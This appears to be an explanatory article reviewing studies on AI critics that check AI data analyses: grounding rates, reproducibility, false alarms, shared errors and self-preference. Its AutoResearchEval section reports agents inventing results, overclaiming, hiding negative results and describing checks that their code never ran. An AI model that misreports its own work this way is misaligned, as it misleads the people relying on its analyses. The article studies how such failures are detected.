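An `infer` step in the same report is also doubtful. It concludes that fraud is concentrated in certain channels, and cites three findings as showing this "independently". The first is that 42.28% of the 25,463 payments with transaction code G, or about 10,770, led to a fraud dispute. The whole dataset has about the same number of disputes (7.79% of 138,236 payments), so practically all the disputed payments had code G. The second finding is that 10.65% of credit card payments led to a dispute, compared with 0.00% of other payments, so practically all the disputes also involved credit cards. These two findings are about the same disputes, so they are not independent evidence. With the graph, a reviewer can find the premises quickly, but still has to do this arithmetic to see the problem.

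### What the grounding rate measures

Jin and colleagues trained a small model to use VeriGraph and tested it on four sets of data analysis tasks. They measured the grounding rate, the share of atomic claims in the answers that a judge model considers supported. VeriGraph scored 87.61%, while the other agents that ran code scored between 59.52% and 78.52%. The lowest score came from Qwen3-8B, the model they had trained to use VeriGraph, running as an ordinary agent. The paper gives VeriGraph's lead as 14.04 points, which is the gap to Claude-4.5-Opus, the agent with the best task score among the others. The gap to GPT-5.4, which had the next-best grounding rate, is 9.09 points.

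The scoring has three steps. A model splits the answer into atomic claims. The software then picks the pieces of evidence that share the most numbers and words with each claim. The judge model decides whether those pieces are enough to support the claim.

The judge checks an ordinary agent's answer against the whole transcript, including the agent's reasoning, code and output, but checks VeriGraph's answer against the chain of claims that led to it. This reflects what each system gives its users to inspect, but it probably makes VeriGraph's answers easier to match, because the system writes them from those same claims. The judge also does not go back to the data. If the final report repeated that fees run from 10% to 99%, the judge would find a claim in the graph with the same wording and would probably count the sentence as supported.

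Jin and colleagues also tested versions of VeriGraph with parts of the training removed, and versions built on smaller and larger models. The task score below combines results from all four sets of tasks.

| Version | Grounding rate | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Full VeriGraph | 87.61% | 73.68 |
| No training on complete analyses | 95.01% | 37.78 |
| No training on single steps | 72.33% | 69.34 |
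| No reinforcement learning | 85.29% | 70.42 |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer | 76.46% | 65.35 |
| Smaller model (4 billion parameters) | 69.41% | 68.28 |
| Larger model (14 billion parameters) | 88.67% | 75.52 |

The version with the highest grounding rate was by far the worst at the tasks. On one set of questions about tables, its score fell from 73.58 to 6.22. This can happen because the grounding rate only counts claims the agent makes, so an agent can get a high rate by making a few safe claims that don't answer the question. Building a graph also does not guarantee good grounding, since several ordinary agents scored above the smaller model's 69.41%.

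Rewarding only the final answer made both scores worse than using no reinforcement learning. The full training also rewards each `infer` step that a judge model rates as justified. This is the closest VeriGraph comes to checking support, and a good judge would reject the step from 18% and 15% to "the discount works". But the judge is used only during training, so no second model checks the finished system's inferences.

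All these grounding rates depend on the judge. Jin and colleagues found that two judge models mostly agreed on 50 examples, but they didn't compare either model with human judgements, so both could be making the same mistakes.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5.5 with their human annotators, giving it the same instructions and file extracts. It accepted about 95% of the numbers that had a proper source, but also 19 of the 53 that did not. It therefore detected unsupported numbers with a recall of 64% and a false alarm rate of about 5%. All 19 that it missed were real numbers from the wrong source.

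Those mistakes would hardly show up in an overall rate. The human annotators found 75% of the 211 numbers to be properly sourced, and the model's verdicts would give about 80%. Yet about one in nine of the numbers the model accepted would not be properly sourced. The model judged only whether a number came from the right place. Deciding whether a conclusion follows from several numbers is often harder, so its performance here may overstate how well models judge inferences. The model also saw only short extracts, whereas some critics can read the code and logs.

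### Reproducing an analysis from its description

*An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the written description of an analysis is complete enough for another model to repeat the analysis. It does not trace individual claims. One model, the analyst, receives a task and writes a workflow (a list of steps), the code and a conclusion. A second model, the inspector, receives the workflow and a few essentials such as the names of the data files, then writes and runs its own code.

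The workflow is reproducible if and only if the two programs produce the same result for the task, even if their code looks quite different. Zeng and colleagues argue that a workflow that passes this test must contain everything needed to repeat the analysis, without relying on assumptions that only the analyst knew.

Suppose the workflow for the discount trial says only "clean the data and compare repeat purchases". The inspector might keep the 12 accounts and get different rates, which would reveal a choice that the workflow left out. If the workflow instead says "drop these 12 test accounts, compute the rate in each group, and conclude that the discount works if the treated rate is higher", the inspector would get 18% and 15% and reach the same conclusion. The analysis would be reproducible but still have both flaws, because the inspector follows the steps without asking whether they are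 right.

Zeng and colleagues tried this with five models, all now old, on 1,032 questions from three benchmarks. GPT-4o was the inspector. A human expert checked 150 of the reproducibility verdicts and agreed with 98.7%, so the method seems to measure reproducibility well. The table shows how often the final answers were correct on the hardest benchmark, DiscoveryBench, when the models were simply told to think step by step. The first column of figures counts analyses whose code did not run as not reproducible, but the last column leaves them out.

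| Model | Share reproducible | Correct if reproducible | Correct if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 24% | 61% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 43% | 42% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 39% | 23% |
| Claude-3.5-sonnet | 21% | 57% | 31% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 37% | 36% |

For four of the models, reproducible analyses were much more likely to be correct. Reproducibility made almost no difference for o3-mini, which produced the most reproducible analyses, and nearly two-thirds of its reproducible answers were wrong. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst and the inspector may both be wrong "in consistent ways". The inspector can also repeat an error by following the workflow's instructions.

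They also conclude that making analyses more reproducible makes them more accurate, but their evidence for this is weaker. Easy questions probably lead to analyses that are both reproducible and correct, which would produce the pattern in the table even if neither caused the other. Better evidence comes from a test in which they told the analyst that the inspector had failed and asked it to try again. Across all three benchmarks, this raised reproducibility by about 12 percentage points but accuracy by only about 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. On DiscoveryBench, o3-mini's reproducibility rose from 55% to 72%, while its accuracy fell from 31.8% to 31.0%.

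Accuracy did rise significantly among the analyses that the models redid, by 4.15 points on average. Some of that gain may have come from the second attempt itself, which gave the models a chance to fix code that had crashed.

Zeng and colleagues intend the inspector to be a first step, after which a human reads the workflow instead of the code. That could save a lot of time if the workflow accurately describes the code. In the discount trial, the human would read "drop these 12 test accounts", but neither the workflow nor the graph would show how the AI analyst knew they were test accounts.

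## What can a second model catch?

A critic could check whether the AI analyst had any evidence that the 12 accounts were test accounts. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes step by step how one critic works. That critic reviews long research projects by AI agents, but the same steps would suit the discount report.

In the study, the critic starts with the task, the full log of the agent's run, its final code and report, and, for some tasks, the correct answer and the program that scores it. The shop's critic would have to do without a correct answer.

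The critic then follows a rubric, a fixed list of what to examine. The study's rubric has a section for each of six stages of research, from planning to the agent's review of its own work, and the critic must fill in every section. According to the researchers, a model asked only to criticise a long transcript tends to pick out whatever stands out most near the end. With a rubric for the discount report, the critic might have to check what evidence supports each exclusion and whether each conclusion follows from its confidence interval.

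The critic may run code to answer such questions. Its instructions are to begin with quick checks, such as whether a number is of a plausible size. It should rerun a calculation only if the number looks suspicious, reading the files can't show whether it is right, and the rerun takes little compute. Computing the interval for the discount trial and looking up the 12 accounts would each take a line or two of code.

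Every objection has to cite something that another reader can check, such as a line in the log, a file name or an exact number. For example, "The code drops 12 rows, and no earlier step in the log reads their account type" would be accepted, but "The exclusion seems questionable" would not. A simple program makes the critic redo any review that is too short, is too repetitive or cites too few of these details, but it does not check whether the objections are right.

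In the last step, the study's critic marks each key claim in the agent's report as pass, partial or fail. In the discount report, "the discount works" should fail. The exclusion is harder to judge because the excluded accounts may still have been test accounts. A critic therefore needs a way to call a judgement unsupported without calling it false.

### What each level of access reveals

How much a critic can find depends on what it receives. The table shows the most it could find in the discount analysis.

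| The critic receives | What it can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The report | The interval runs from about -2.1 to 8.1 points, so "works" does not follow; the report gives no evidence for "test accounts" | Whether the AI analyst looked up the accounts |
| The report and the transcript | No lookup took place; any earlier analyses that the report leaves out | Whether the accounts were test accounts |
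| All artifacts, to read | How the records describe the 12 accounts; whether "purchases" includes replacement shipments, if the files document it | Anything that needs a new computation on the full data |
| All artifacts, with permission to run code | How the result changes with the 12 accounts put back, or with another definition of a repeat purchase | Whether the shop's records are right |

Several cases from the study show why reading the report alone is often not enough to catch an unsupported judgement. One agent wrote that removing half of a small neural network's connections cut its energy use to about 596 picojoules. The agent's results file gave 1,191.4, the same as for the full network. The agent had halved the number in the text, assuming that the removed connections would use no energy.

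In another run, the report described a robustness check that catalogued 30 statements from one historical text and 14 from another. The code contained no such catalogue, only 21 features that the agent had scored itself. A model that graded the run without checking the code gave it full marks.

Sometimes a critic has to follow the calculation itself. In a weather-forecasting run, the code divided by the wrong dimension of a table, which inflated every error figure by about 41%. This didn't change how the forecasting systems compared with each other, so nothing in the report looked wrong.

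### Flaws in 800 research runs

The study's benchmark, AutoResearchEval, consists of 100 tasks from published papers in seven fields. For each task, an agent was told what was known before the paper and what question remained open, but not what the paper found. It then had to plan a study, search the literature, run code, interpret the results, write a report and review its own work. Seventy tasks were open-ended and 30 had a numerical target. Eight combinations of model and software each attempted every task, for a total of 800 runs.

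Human experts read complete runs and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. Three of them then labelled a sample of 50 runs, refining the definitions over five rounds until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.85. The critic, which used Claude Opus 5, reviewed all 800 runs and found 12,712 failures, or about 16 different patterns per run. The table shows the patterns most relevant to unsupported judgements.

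| Failure pattern | Runs | Share of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent names a serious flaw in its own work but does not fix it | 660 | 82.5% |
| The report overclaims and conceals negative results | 625 | 78.1% |
| The conclusion does not follow from the method or output | 620 | 77.5% |
| The code differs from the method in the report | 577 | 72.1% |
| The report leaves out critical limitations | 498 | 62.2% |
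| The agent notes contrary evidence but ignores it in the conclusion | 486 | 60.8% |
| Claims in the report do not trace back to the code or logs | 484 | 60.5% |
| The agent invents results | 125 | 15.6% |

The models differed most in how often they invented results, which the critic found in 3 of 100 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and 36 of 100 by Qwen3.7-max. Overclaiming was among the ten most common patterns for every model, so a stronger AI analyst may have less need of a critic to catch invented results but just as much need of one to check its conclusions.

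The most common pattern is discouraging because finding a flaw often changed nothing. One agent reported that a simple model forecast a building's energy use with 22.4% less error than a neural network. But the neural network had learned so little that it did only slightly better than always predicting the average. In its own review, the agent called the finding "uninterpretable", yet the abstract still opened with the 22.4%. A critic's objection could also change nothing unless someone has to resolve it before the report goes out.

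The 78.1% figure depends on the critic's judgement, and the study's procedure pushed the critic to find fault. A normal review had to contain at least 28 issues to pass the automatic check. If a review failed, the next attempt had to list at least five more issues. The critic also had to describe real strengths and give each issue its most charitable reading, which may have offset some of this pressure, but it probably still included some weak objections to meet the quota.

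### Transcript or full artifacts?

The researchers compared this critic with a simpler one on the 50 runs that the experts had labelled. Both used Claude Opus 5, but the simpler critic received only the transcript and answered in a single call. The scores below measure how closely each critic agreed with the experts about which of the 45 patterns each run contained.

| Measure | Transcript, single call | Agent with all artifacts |
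|---|---|---|
| Precision | 70.2% | 85.4% |
| Recall | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The agent missed about half as many failures as the simpler critic, and a larger share of its objections were right, so its higher recall did not come just from objecting more often. The study does not report false alarm rates, but its other scores imply that the simpler critic wrongly reported about 9% of absent patterns and the agent about 4%.

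The researchers conclude that critics need the artifacts in practice. That is plausible, given cases like the invented catalogue, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access to the artifacts. The agent also had a detailed rubric, up to 90 turns instead of one, the ability to run code, a check that sent back weak reviews and, for some tasks, the correct answer. Any of these could have helped. A test of access alone would remove only the artifacts and keep everything else the same.

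Results may also be worse on new runs, because the experts had refined the patterns on the same 50 runs and the critic's rules came partly from its own earlier mistakes in the project. The scores also imply that the experts found about 11 patterns per run in the sample, while the critic found 16 per run across all 800. The sample may have contained better runs than average, or the critic may have been too harsh on the rest.

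The scores also don't show how well the critic recognises overclaiming, because the study does not break them down by pattern. The researchers consider the labels more reliable for failures that leave a trace in the files than for those that require judging the agent's reasoning. On that basis, the missing lookup should be easier to catch than a conclusion that subtly goes beyond its evidence.

### Critics that object to everything

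When asked for a review, models sometimes object to everything. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models short statistical claims, one at a time, and asked them to review each for any statistical issues. Some claims were valid and others contained a planted flaw. All six models criticised every valid claim. If any criticism counts as an objection, their recall and false alarm rate were both 100%.

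Pradhan and Goley therefore sorted the reviews of flawed claims by whether they named the actual flaw, raised only other concerns, or raised none. In the discount example, a critic might respond to "the discount works" by asking whether the trial ran over Christmas. The critic would be challenging an unsupported judgement but missing the main problem, which is that the gap could easily be due to chance.

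Three of the planted flaws were in the numbers:

- A customer retention rate of 75% from 2,400 accounts came with a 95% interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. The usual formula gives about 73.3% to 76.7%.
- An advertising trial in 14 regions had a p-value of 0.00003. There are only 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two groups of seven, so a test that compares the actual split with all the others can't produce a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003.
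- A disease estimate cited a correlation of 0.97 between sewage and clinical data, although measurement error in the two should keep it below about 0.75.

The table shows how often each model named the actual flaw.

| Model | Impossible interval | Impossible p-value | Implausible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 15% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 7% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 84% |
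| Qwen 32B | 95% | 1% | 93% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 97% | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 23% | 20% |

These are all older models, and newer ones may do better on the p-value. Another model sorted the reviews, and a human who sorted 100 of them agreed with it on 95. In the other five, the human thought the reviewer had named the flaw and the sorting model disagreed, so the true rates may be slightly higher.

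The 100% false alarm rate probably overstates how often the critic was wrong. The prompt invited criticism, and a claim of a few sentences leaves a lot open, such as how the company defined retention. A careful statistician might also have questioned one of the valid claims, which gave an interval of 72% to 78% for the same 2,400 accounts, about 1.7 times as wide as the usual formula gives.

The models were much less critical when a flawed claim appeared in a workplace chat where four sources disagreed and someone asked for a best estimate. Claude Opus 4.5, which had caught the impossible interval every time in isolation, questioned it in only 15% of these chats, and in about two-thirds of those it still endorsed the source. Nobody had asked for a review in the chats, so the two tests are not directly comparable. But the result is a good reason to explicitly ask a critic to check each judgement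 separately instead of asking for a general opinion of the report.

Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of the kinds of statistical error in the test. They scored each model's trust in the suspect source from 0, if its estimate matched the average of the other sources, to 1, if it matched the suspect source. With the checklist, Opus 4.5's score fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics, but also from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, which seems too strong for Opus, since its score fell about twice as far for impossible statistics as for valid ones. It also seems too strong for GPT-5.4, whose score fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones. Haiku, Qwen and OLMo showed no useful reduction in trust. Even the better results relied on a checklist written by someone who already had the errors in mind.

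Other tests have found much lower false alarm rates. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) had five models check database queries, a task close to part of an AI analyst's work. On 15 correct queries, one DeepSeek model raised a false alarm 47% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33%, while o3-mini and another DeepSeek model never did. That second DeepSeek model also detected a problem in 67 of 75 faulty queries, so it did not avoid false alarms by passing most queries. But with only 15 correct queries, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as 20%.

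*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gave AI reviewers scientific papers with no planted errors. A panel assessed each objection on its merits and judged fewer than 10% clearly false for most reviewers. This figure is a share of objections, not a false alarm rate, so a reviewer could object to every paper and still do well if its objections were reasonable. That difference in measures probably explains much of the gap between these results and the 100% in Pradhan and Goley's test.

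The panel found objections to mathematics the least reliable. Among the strongest systems, it judged 30% of these objections clearly false for astrophysics papers and 67% for machine learning papers, compared with 3% of general objections. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5 made fewer false objections to the machine learning papers (9 instead of 12), but its total objections fell from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%.

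### What an objection is worth

Suppose the shop has a longer report with 50 judgements, of which 10 are unsupported. With a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 25%, the shop's critic catches 8 of the 10 unsupported judgements and wrongly flags 10 of the 40 sound ones.

| | Unsupported | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic objects | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Critic passes | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| Total | 10 | 40 | 50 |

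Only 8 of the 18 objections are right, a precision of 44%, but the critic is still useful. Someone who checked all 18 objections would find 8 of the unsupported judgements, whereas someone who checked 18 judgements at random would find between three and four on average. Before the review, each judgement had a 20% chance of being unsupported. An objection raises that chance to 44%, and a pass lowers it to 2 in 32, or about 6%, so a judgement that passes may still be unsupported.

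If the critic flagged all 50 judgements, each would still have a 20% chance of being unsupported, so the shop would learn nothing. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of models that check whether documents are up to date, accounts for this by subtracting a reviewer's false alarm rate on matching correct answers from the share of faults it catches. On a similar score, the shop's critic would get 55 points and one that flags everything would get zero.

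Overall accuracy is a much worse guide. The shop's critic is right about 38 of the 50 judgements, or 76%. A critic that never objected would be right about 40 of them, or 80%, but would catch none of the unsupported judgements.

The shop should accept more false alarms when each one is quick to check. Looking up 12 accounts takes minutes, so it is worth doing even if most such objections turn out to be wrong. Objections that only another trial could settle need to be right far more often to be worth checking.

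### Who decides what is a flaw?

All these measures need an answer key, and each way of making one has its own bias. Planting errors is the easiest way to measure recall, because the researcher knows where the errors are, but the result depends heavily on which errors the researcher picks. Recall averaged 99% for the impossible interval and 8% for the impossible p-value across Pradhan and Goley's six models.

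Planted errors can also be easier to find than natural ones. If someone changes the control group's 15% to 10% in the discount report, a critic only has to compare the report with the output, which still shows 15%. The unchecked exclusion creates no such mismatch.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) also acknowledges that its test may overstate recall, because a model wrote the errors and models may tend to plant the kinds of error that other models notice. The test also can't measure precision, because an objection to an unaltered passage could be a false alarm or could point to a real flaw in the original.

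Using natural errors avoids these problems, but people have to find the errors first, and they miss some. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that looks for unstated limitations in scientific papers. Its developers examined 100 of its objections that matched nothing in the answer key. They judged that 40 were correct but more specific than the key, 27 were plausibly valid, 20 repeated limitations the papers already stated, and only 13 were factually wrong. The developers may have been generous to their own system, but some of these apparent false alarms surely pointed to real flaws.

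If 4 of the shop's 10 false alarms were real flaws missing from the answer key, the critic's precision would be 12 in 18, or 67%, instead of 44%. Recall can be wrong too, because the count leaves out any flaw that neither the people nor the critic noticed. If those flaws are the hardest to find, recall looks too high.

Researchers can also have a model write the answer key, which is often the only practical way to label hundreds of long runs. The scores then measure how well the critic agrees with that model. If both miss the same flaw, the scores won't show that the critic missed it. A critic can also share blind spots with the AI analyst it reviews. AutoResearchEval and Pradhan and Goley both compared some model labels with human ones, which shows how often the two agree but can't reveal flaws that the humans also missed.

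Another shortcut, counting work as sound whenever its final answer is right, can be misleading. The evidence for this comes from geometry, not data analysis. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) had a small model attempt each problem 16 times. For each of 195 problems that the model had answered correctly at least once, they chose one solution with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. GPT-5.4, acting as the critic, saw one solution at a time, without the correct answer, and judged whether the written steps followed from the given facts.

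The critic refuted all 195 solutions with wrong answers. Of the 195 with right answers, it called 12 supported, 181 refuted and 2 uncertain. Many of those 181 seem to contain real errors, such as invented relations between shapes or theorems applied where their conditions did not hold. Counting every right answer as sound work would give a false alarm rate of 93%, which is probably too high.

Human reviewers checked 20 of the critic's verdicts on solutions with right answers and agreed with all of them, and a second model agreed on 33 of 34. However, the human reviewers checked only 8 of the 181 refutations, which is a small sample. Yue and Qu also note that the critic may have been too strict in about 12% of the refutations, which involved facts that the written problem did not fully settle. Even without those, it would have refuted most of the solutions with right answers.

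The same mistake is possible in data analysis. If a later, larger trial showed that the discount works, someone could wrongly count the critic's objection to the original conclusion as a false alarm.

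## Does it matter whether the critic is a different model?

If the model that analysed the discount trial also reviews the report, it may accept the claim that "the discount works" for the same reason it made the claim. The shop could make the critic more independent by switching to another company's model, but there are other ways. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) distinguishes several, including the four in this table. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, so a critic with different weights is a different model.

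| What the shop changes | How it could help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The critic works in a fresh session | The conversation that led to the conclusion no longer influences the review | The same model may repeat its mistake |
| The critic has no memory of earlier reviews | It judges a revised report as a whole, not just whether its last objections were met | It may miss the same flaw every time |
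| The critic does not see the AI analyst's reasoning | A plausible excuse for dropping the 12 accounts can't sway it | It may also lose evidence it needs |
| The critic has different weights | It may know things that the AI analyst does not | Both models may have learned the same mistake |

Hiding the AI analyst's reasoning from the critic can also hide evidence the critic needs. The shop's critic needs the log to discover that nobody looked up the 12 accounts, but the log is often in the same transcript as the analyst's explanations. The shop could remove only the explanations and keep the code, the outputs and the record of what ran, though Song did not test that combination.

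### Why two models can miss the same flaw

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, and sometimes on the outputs of other models. If that text often presents a rise from 15% to 18% as a success without mentioning that it could be due to chance, two models from different companies could both learn to accept "the discount works". The critic would then raise no objection, and the shop might wrongly take this as confirmation.

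*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. The study compared pairs of models, drawn from 71, on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would match 33% of the time. On a second set of questions with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so a strong critic from another company may be less independent than it seems.

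*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* attributes some of the wrong answers shared by nearly all models to a flawed test, so those answers may have been correct.

Shared errors also affect how models judge each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, the marking model overrated those that were less accurate than itself. It marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

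Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model got 51% right on a multiple-choice version of the same questions and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

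Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Those models are old, and the study tested them on multiple-choice questions, which is very different from reviewing an analysis. But if the trend has continued, using a critic from a different company now adds less independence than it used to.

### Song's experiment

Song tested different kinds of independence directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing function. Song then compared ten kinds of review, running each three times on every piece, for 900 sessions in total. He excluded 30 sessions with untrustworthy records and 14 that had failed, which left 856.

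The main score is F1, which is high only if both precision and recall are high. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The shop's critic from the earlier example, with a precision of 44% and a recall of 80%, has an F1 of 57%. A critic that objects to all 50 judgements in that example has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 20%, so its F1 is 33%.

In the table, "request" means the instructions Claude received when it wrote the piece. Song averaged the F1 scores from each session, so the last column differs slightly from the F1 calculated from the two columns before it.

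| Reviewer | What it saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Work and request | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | Work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, same session | Whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
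| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work and request | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work and request | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude, fresh session as a sub-agent | Work and request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude, second review in the same session | Whole conversation and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, but its lead over a fresh session of Claude was not statistically significant. The two may still differ by a few points, which a test with 30 pieces of work could easily miss. Using a different model did not always help, since Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in the same session.

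Which model did better also depended on the type of work, which the averages don't show. On code, Claude's fresh sessions had an F1 of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and Claude 24.5%, and every review by a different model scored higher than every review by Claude. A data analysis contains both code and prose, so this might be a reason to use both models, but Song did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

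Only the second review in the same session differed significantly from a review in a fresh session of Claude. It did worse, but the comparison is a little unfair because the prompt in Song's script told the model to focus on parts it had not pointed out before, and Song scored the second review by itself. In the first of the three runs, the two reviews together found 53 of the 150 planted errors. Pairs of fresh reviews found between 45 and 64, so repeating a review in the same session was not clearly worse at finding errors. It did produce more objections that matched no planted error.

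### How much do their findings overlap?

Two reviewers with similar scores can still find different errors. These are the counts from the first run, in which both models saw only the work.

| | GPT-5.4 found it | GPT-5.4 missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude found it | 35 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude missed it | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors (56.7%). Two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%), a statistically significant difference. However, a single review by GPT-5.4 also found 64, so the mixed pair may have done better mainly because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because it was a different model.

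Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews gives a better estimate of the benefit of using a different model. On the 29 pieces where no session had failed, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of 4.1 percentage points with an interval from -2.1 to 10.3. On these numbers, using GPT-5.4 for both reviews would give about two-thirds of the mixed pair's 14-point lead over two Claude reviews.

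If the two models' misses were independent, they would both miss about 54 of the 150 errors (94/150 × 86/150 = 36%) and together find the other 96. In fact, they both missed 65 and together found 85. Shared training could explain the extra misses, but so could errors that are hard for any reviewer to spot, and these counts aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Even so, reviews by different models overlapped somewhat less than reviews by the same model. When Claude did two reviews in fresh sessions, both reviews found an average of 52% of the errors that at least one of them found. The average was 59% when GPT-5.4 did both reviews and 46% when each model did one.

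The 56.7% is also a favourable figure, because the headline comparison uses the best of Claude's three runs, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across the possible combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, while pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

### What the experiment can't settle

A program decided whether each objection matched a planted error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It could credit an objection for naming the right line, even if the objection was about something else. It also compared keywords with descriptions in Korean, although 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files, and Song has no record of which folder it ran in. None of its objections mentions the answer key, but GPT-5.4 could still have seen it.

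Claude generated the planted errors, which might have made them easier or harder for Claude to find. The experiment also used only one model at each level of capability, so it can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a more capable one.

None of the 30 pieces was a data analysis. Song also tried two small data tasks, spotting unusual prices at agricultural auctions and dating recessions from economic figures. Every reviewer got every scored case right, so the tasks were too easy to reveal any difference between reviewers. Song also reanalysed published results from another benchmark, where older models had checked 900 answers for errors. When a different model's review replaced one of two same-model reviews, recall rose by only 0.5 points (interval -1.2 to 2.2).

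For the shop, this is modest evidence for having each model do one review if it can run two. It is much weaker evidence that a different model would be the better choice for a single review.

### A different critic or a better one?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that helps with this choice. It says how often two models both accept a false claim, and it works equally well for critics that miss flaws. If the critics miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the flaws, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

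share that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)) √(m₂(1 − m₂)).

The first term is what both would miss if their misses were independent, and the second is the extra overlap, which is zero when the correlation is zero. Song's counts give a correlation of about 0.31.

Suppose the shop's critic misses 20% of unsupported judgements, and the shop adds a second critic with the same miss rate. If the correlation between their misses is 0.3, both miss 8.8% of unsupported judgements (0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16). Choosing a more independent second critic, with a correlation of 0.2, would reduce that to 7.2%. Choosing a better one, which misses only 10%, would reduce it to 5.6% with the correlation at 0.3. In this example, the shop gains more from a better critic than from a more independent one.

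Gorbett and colleagues found much the same with 15 open-weight models that judged true and false statements. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the verdicts another way, pairing across families raised that share slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

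They also suggest catching some shared errors without an answer key by asking each model about a claim and its opposite in separate prompts. One of their examples pairs "61 is smaller than 72" with "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. This method exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors in the models' written answers. It can't expose the rest, where both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

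### Adding more critics

A team that doubts a single critic might use a panel instead. Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. This task resembles checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people.

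The nine judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula, the panel therefore carries as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as its best member (71.8%). On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel. People often disagreed about these sentences too, so some of the answers counted as shared errors may be defensible readings.

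Kohli counted majority votes, which can discard a correct objection if only one judge raises it. The shop could instead check every objection from any critic. That would keep these correct objections but leave more false alarms to check. Even then, a third critic may add little. When Song added Gemini 2.5 Pro to the mixed pair, the number of errors caught rose from 85 to 87.

### Do models go easy on their own work?

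Self-preference is a model's tendency to judge its own outputs too favourably. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests for it on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as whether code passes a given test. For outputs that failed the check, the paper compares how often a judge wrongly passed its own work with how often it wrongly passed the work of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 between these two rates means no self-preference.

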